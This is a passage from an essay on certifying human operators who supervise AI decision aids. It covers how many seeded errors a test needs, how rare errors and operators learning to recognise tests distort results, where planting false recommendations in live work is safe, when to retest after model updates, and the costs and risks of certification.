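The bottom row also gives the number of correct recommendations needed to show a false override rate of no more than 5%. A test of 140 cases could therefore contain 14 wrong recommendations and 126 correct ones. To pass, an operator would have to catch all 14 errors and reject no more than two of the correct ones. At three minutes a case, the test would take seven hours.

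Many good operators would fail this test. An operator who catches 90% of errors in the long run has only a 23% chance of catching 14 in a row, and one who catches 95% would still fail about half the time. Allowing retakes helps good operators pass, but it also helps weaker candidates. An operator with a true catch rate of 80% has a 4% chance of passing on each attempt and a 13% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

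A longer test is fairer. With 82 seeded errors and up to ten misses allowed, an operator who catches 90% of errors would pass about four times out of five, and a pass would still show a catch rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. But if one recommendation in ten is wrong, the test needs 820 cases, which would take 41 hours at three minutes each. An employer that can't run a test this long has to accept either less confidence in the result or more failures among competent staff.

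These figures also apply only if all the errors are of one kind. If seven of the 14 are missed alarms and seven are false diagnoses, a perfect score is weak evidence about either kind alone. The AutoCAMS students who learned to check for one kind of failure did not become more careful about the other. To show a catch rate of 80% separately for detection, diagnosis and recommended action, a test would need 14 errors of each kind, or 42 in all.

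Examiners can also combine the two rates into d′. A perfect catch rate makes d′ infinite, so statisticians usually add half a case to each count before calculating it. With that correction, an operator who catches 14 of 14 errors and rejects two of 126 right recommendations scores about 3.9. Employers can use d′ to compare operators or training courses, but it should not replace the two limits, because an operator who rarely overrides anything can have a high d′ and still miss a dangerous number of errors.

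### When real errors are rare

An operator who encounters two real errors a year would need seven years to catch 14, even if she missed none, so a test has to contain far more errors than her job does.

A test can be easier than the job if the AI's recommendations are wrong more often in the test than at work. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If operators of decision aids behave similarly, someone who catches 84% of the errors in a test where a tenth of the recommendations are wrong might catch only 70% in a job where one in a hundred is wrong.

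In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets are rare, people mainly become more inclined to answer that nothing is there. Their ability to tell images with a target from images without one changes much less. In override terms, the catch rate and the false override rate both fall while d′ stays roughly the same. An examiner who reports only the catch rate would mistake this shift for a loss of skill.

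Seeding errors during ordinary work reduces the problem. If an operator handles 50 recommendations a shift and one in every 200 is a seeded error, she would meet 14 seeded errors in 56 shifts, or about three months of full-time work. She would face them when tired, busy or bored, which an annual examination can't reproduce. Seeding would also make errors more common, which might improve her performance as well as measure it. If so, the results would not show how she performs without seeded errors.

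An employer can get an answer sooner by pooling results. If 20 operators each meet five seeded errors a month, the employer will have 100 decisions after one month and a fair estimate of the group's catch rate. That is enough to judge a course or a display, but not to license an individual operator.

### Where live seeding is safe

Threat image projection is safe because a message corrects the screener's mistake before anything happens to the bag. American officials still switched it off after the September 2001 attacks, partly because they feared that a screener who mistook a projected bomb for a real one could cause panic. Before planting false recommendations in a live system, an employer has to be sure that it can reveal each one before anyone acts on it.

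In hospitals, seeding test cases is easiest where staff read images away from the patient. The software can insert an old scan with a known result and a wrong AI report into a radiologist's list, then reveal the test as soon as she records her conclusion and before anything enters a patient's file. The cases would take up some of her time, so they should not go into an urgent list. Seeding is much more dangerous at the bedside. A false dosage recommendation for a real patient could reach a nurse or pharmacist before the correction does, and ward staff would realize that an invented patient wasn't real.

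British breast screening already tests its readers separately from their daily work. In the PERFORMS scheme, they regularly assess sets of 60 difficult mammograms with known results. The scheme was designed for people reading without AI, but its organisers could add AI suggestions to the cases, some of them deliberately wrong.

Test results need cautious interpretation because an artificial test can understate a person's ability as well as overstate it. In 2008, David Gur and colleagues ran an experiment in which nine radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read at work. The radiologists had done better at work and had differed less from one another.

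Control rooms should seed most false recommendations on a simulator. On the real plant, the software could block the command when an operator accepts one, but she might already have adjusted something else in response. A seeded fault could also distract her from a real one.

Nobody should seed false tracks into a weapon system that can fire, since a false track led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18 in 2003. Test data can cause trouble even on a display that is not connected to launchers. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack meant for testing appeared on live warning screens at the headquarters of North American air defense, and fighters took off before staff established that it was false. Crews can practise on live consoles only if the launchers are physically disconnected and everyone up the chain of command knows that an exercise is under way.

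### Operators who learn to recognise the test

Airport screeners who see the same projected gun every few weeks may come to recognise the picture, and a badly made image may have edges that real objects lack. Either problem will raise the screeners' catch rate without improving security. European rules let airports count threat image projection towards a screener's recurrent training only if the library contains at least 6,000 images, which gives an idea of how much material a long-running test needs.

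An aid's errors are hard to imitate. An examiner who invents a wrong diagnosis may make it cruder than the aid's real mistakes, or write it in a different style. A better method is to replay errors the aid has actually made, with the original data. Someone must first find and record those errors, so a hospital that never checks its aid's output against later results will have no real errors to replay.

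Employers can test whether operators have learned to recognize seeded errors by comparing how often they catch new ones and reused ones. If operators catch 95% of the reused errors and 70% of the new ones, 70% is closer to their true detection rate. Employers can also vary the intervals between seeded errors, since an operator who expects one every Monday will check more carefully on Mondays.

Operators may also treat a real error as another test. A screener who thinks a bomb is probably a projected image may report it without urgency. Prompt feedback helps because she learns within seconds whether the image was false. Staff should handle every suspected error as real until the software shows that it was a test.

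### Retesting after a model update

A test result describes one operator working with one version of an aid. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions of a diagnostic aid on the same 2,000 cases with known answers. The old version gets 100 wrong, all in familiar ways. The new version gets 60 wrong, but 20 of those errors are of a kind the old one never made. If the hospital's radiologists catch 90% of familiar errors and 40% of unfamiliar ones, they would miss 10 errors with the old version and 16 with the new one.

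| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 100 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar errors | 0 | 20 |
| Errors the radiologists catch | 90 | 36 + 8 = 44 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 16 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 73% |

The update made the aid more accurate, but more of its errors now reach patients. A hospital that tracked only the aid's accuracy would think the update had made care safer.

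This comparison suggests a rule for retesting. The employer or supplier runs each new version on a fixed set of cases and looks for errors that the old version did not make. Operators can keep their certificates until the next scheduled test unless there are new errors. In that case, they need practice on the new errors and a short test made up mainly of them, but need not repeat the rest of their certification. Operators may remember cases they have practised on, so the test needs different ones. In the example, a 14-error test would therefore leave only six of the 20 new errors for practice. Small hospitals would probably have to share cases to have enough.

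Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals agree on a way for suppliers to notify them of updates that might require an unplanned check of the tool's performance. A hospital could use the same notice to decide whether to retest its staff. Under the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system will have to describe its accuracy and the known circumstances that can lead to risks, which would give an examiner a list of errors to start from.

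Some aids change too often for operators' certificates to stay current, for example when a supplier updates the model every week and does not let customers delay the update. A hospital that depends on clinicians to catch such an aid's errors should insist on a fixed version in its contract or choose another product.

### The case against certification

Even a modest test takes a lot of staff time. If 200 clinicians each spend seven hours a year on the 140-case test, the hospital loses 1,400 hours of clinical work, most of a full-time clinician's year, and must also pay people to write the cases. A radiologist who uses five aids would need 35 hours a year. The small clinics that Walders had in mind could not manage this on their own.

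Supporters of testing can reply that most aids do not need it. A wrong suggestion from software that drafts appointment letters does little harm, and how often the operator catches errors matters less where an independent safeguard would catch them. A national body could also write one set of test cases for all hospitals, much as PERFORMS does for breast screening. These replies are convincing for common aids, such as those that read chest X-rays, but weaker for an aid used at only one refinery, because nobody else can share the cost of its test scenarios.

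A certificate can also give false assurance, because an operator who passes may still miss an unfamiliar error on a night shift. Managers may rely on her certificate when they buy a less accurate aid or assign her a third unit to supervise. This would repeat the problem Green describes, in which people accept a bad system because it promises human oversight. The best protection is to state on the certificate what the test covered, including the version of the aid, the kinds of error and the workload, and to make the certificate lapse when any of these changes. It still would not cover errors that nobody has foreseen, because no test can include them.

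Opponents are also right to worry that certification could shift blame to operators. After an accident, an employer could point out that the operator had passed a test on exactly this kind of mistake. The AI Act's general duty is less open to this abuse because it requires the employer to provide competent people and support them. If scores on errors planted in live work go into disciplinary records, operators will also have a reason to protect those scores by overriding whenever they are in doubt.

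Test results can also protect operators, provided the employer must keep the results for the whole group and disclose them after an accident. Suppose 40 certified radiologists are shown the same seeded error and 30 miss it. The hospital then knows that the aid or its display is misleading, and if the same error later harms a patient, the hospital can't plausibly blame one radiologist. Employers could use individual results from live seeding only to decide who needs more practice, and base certification decisions only on a formal test that the operator knows she is taking.
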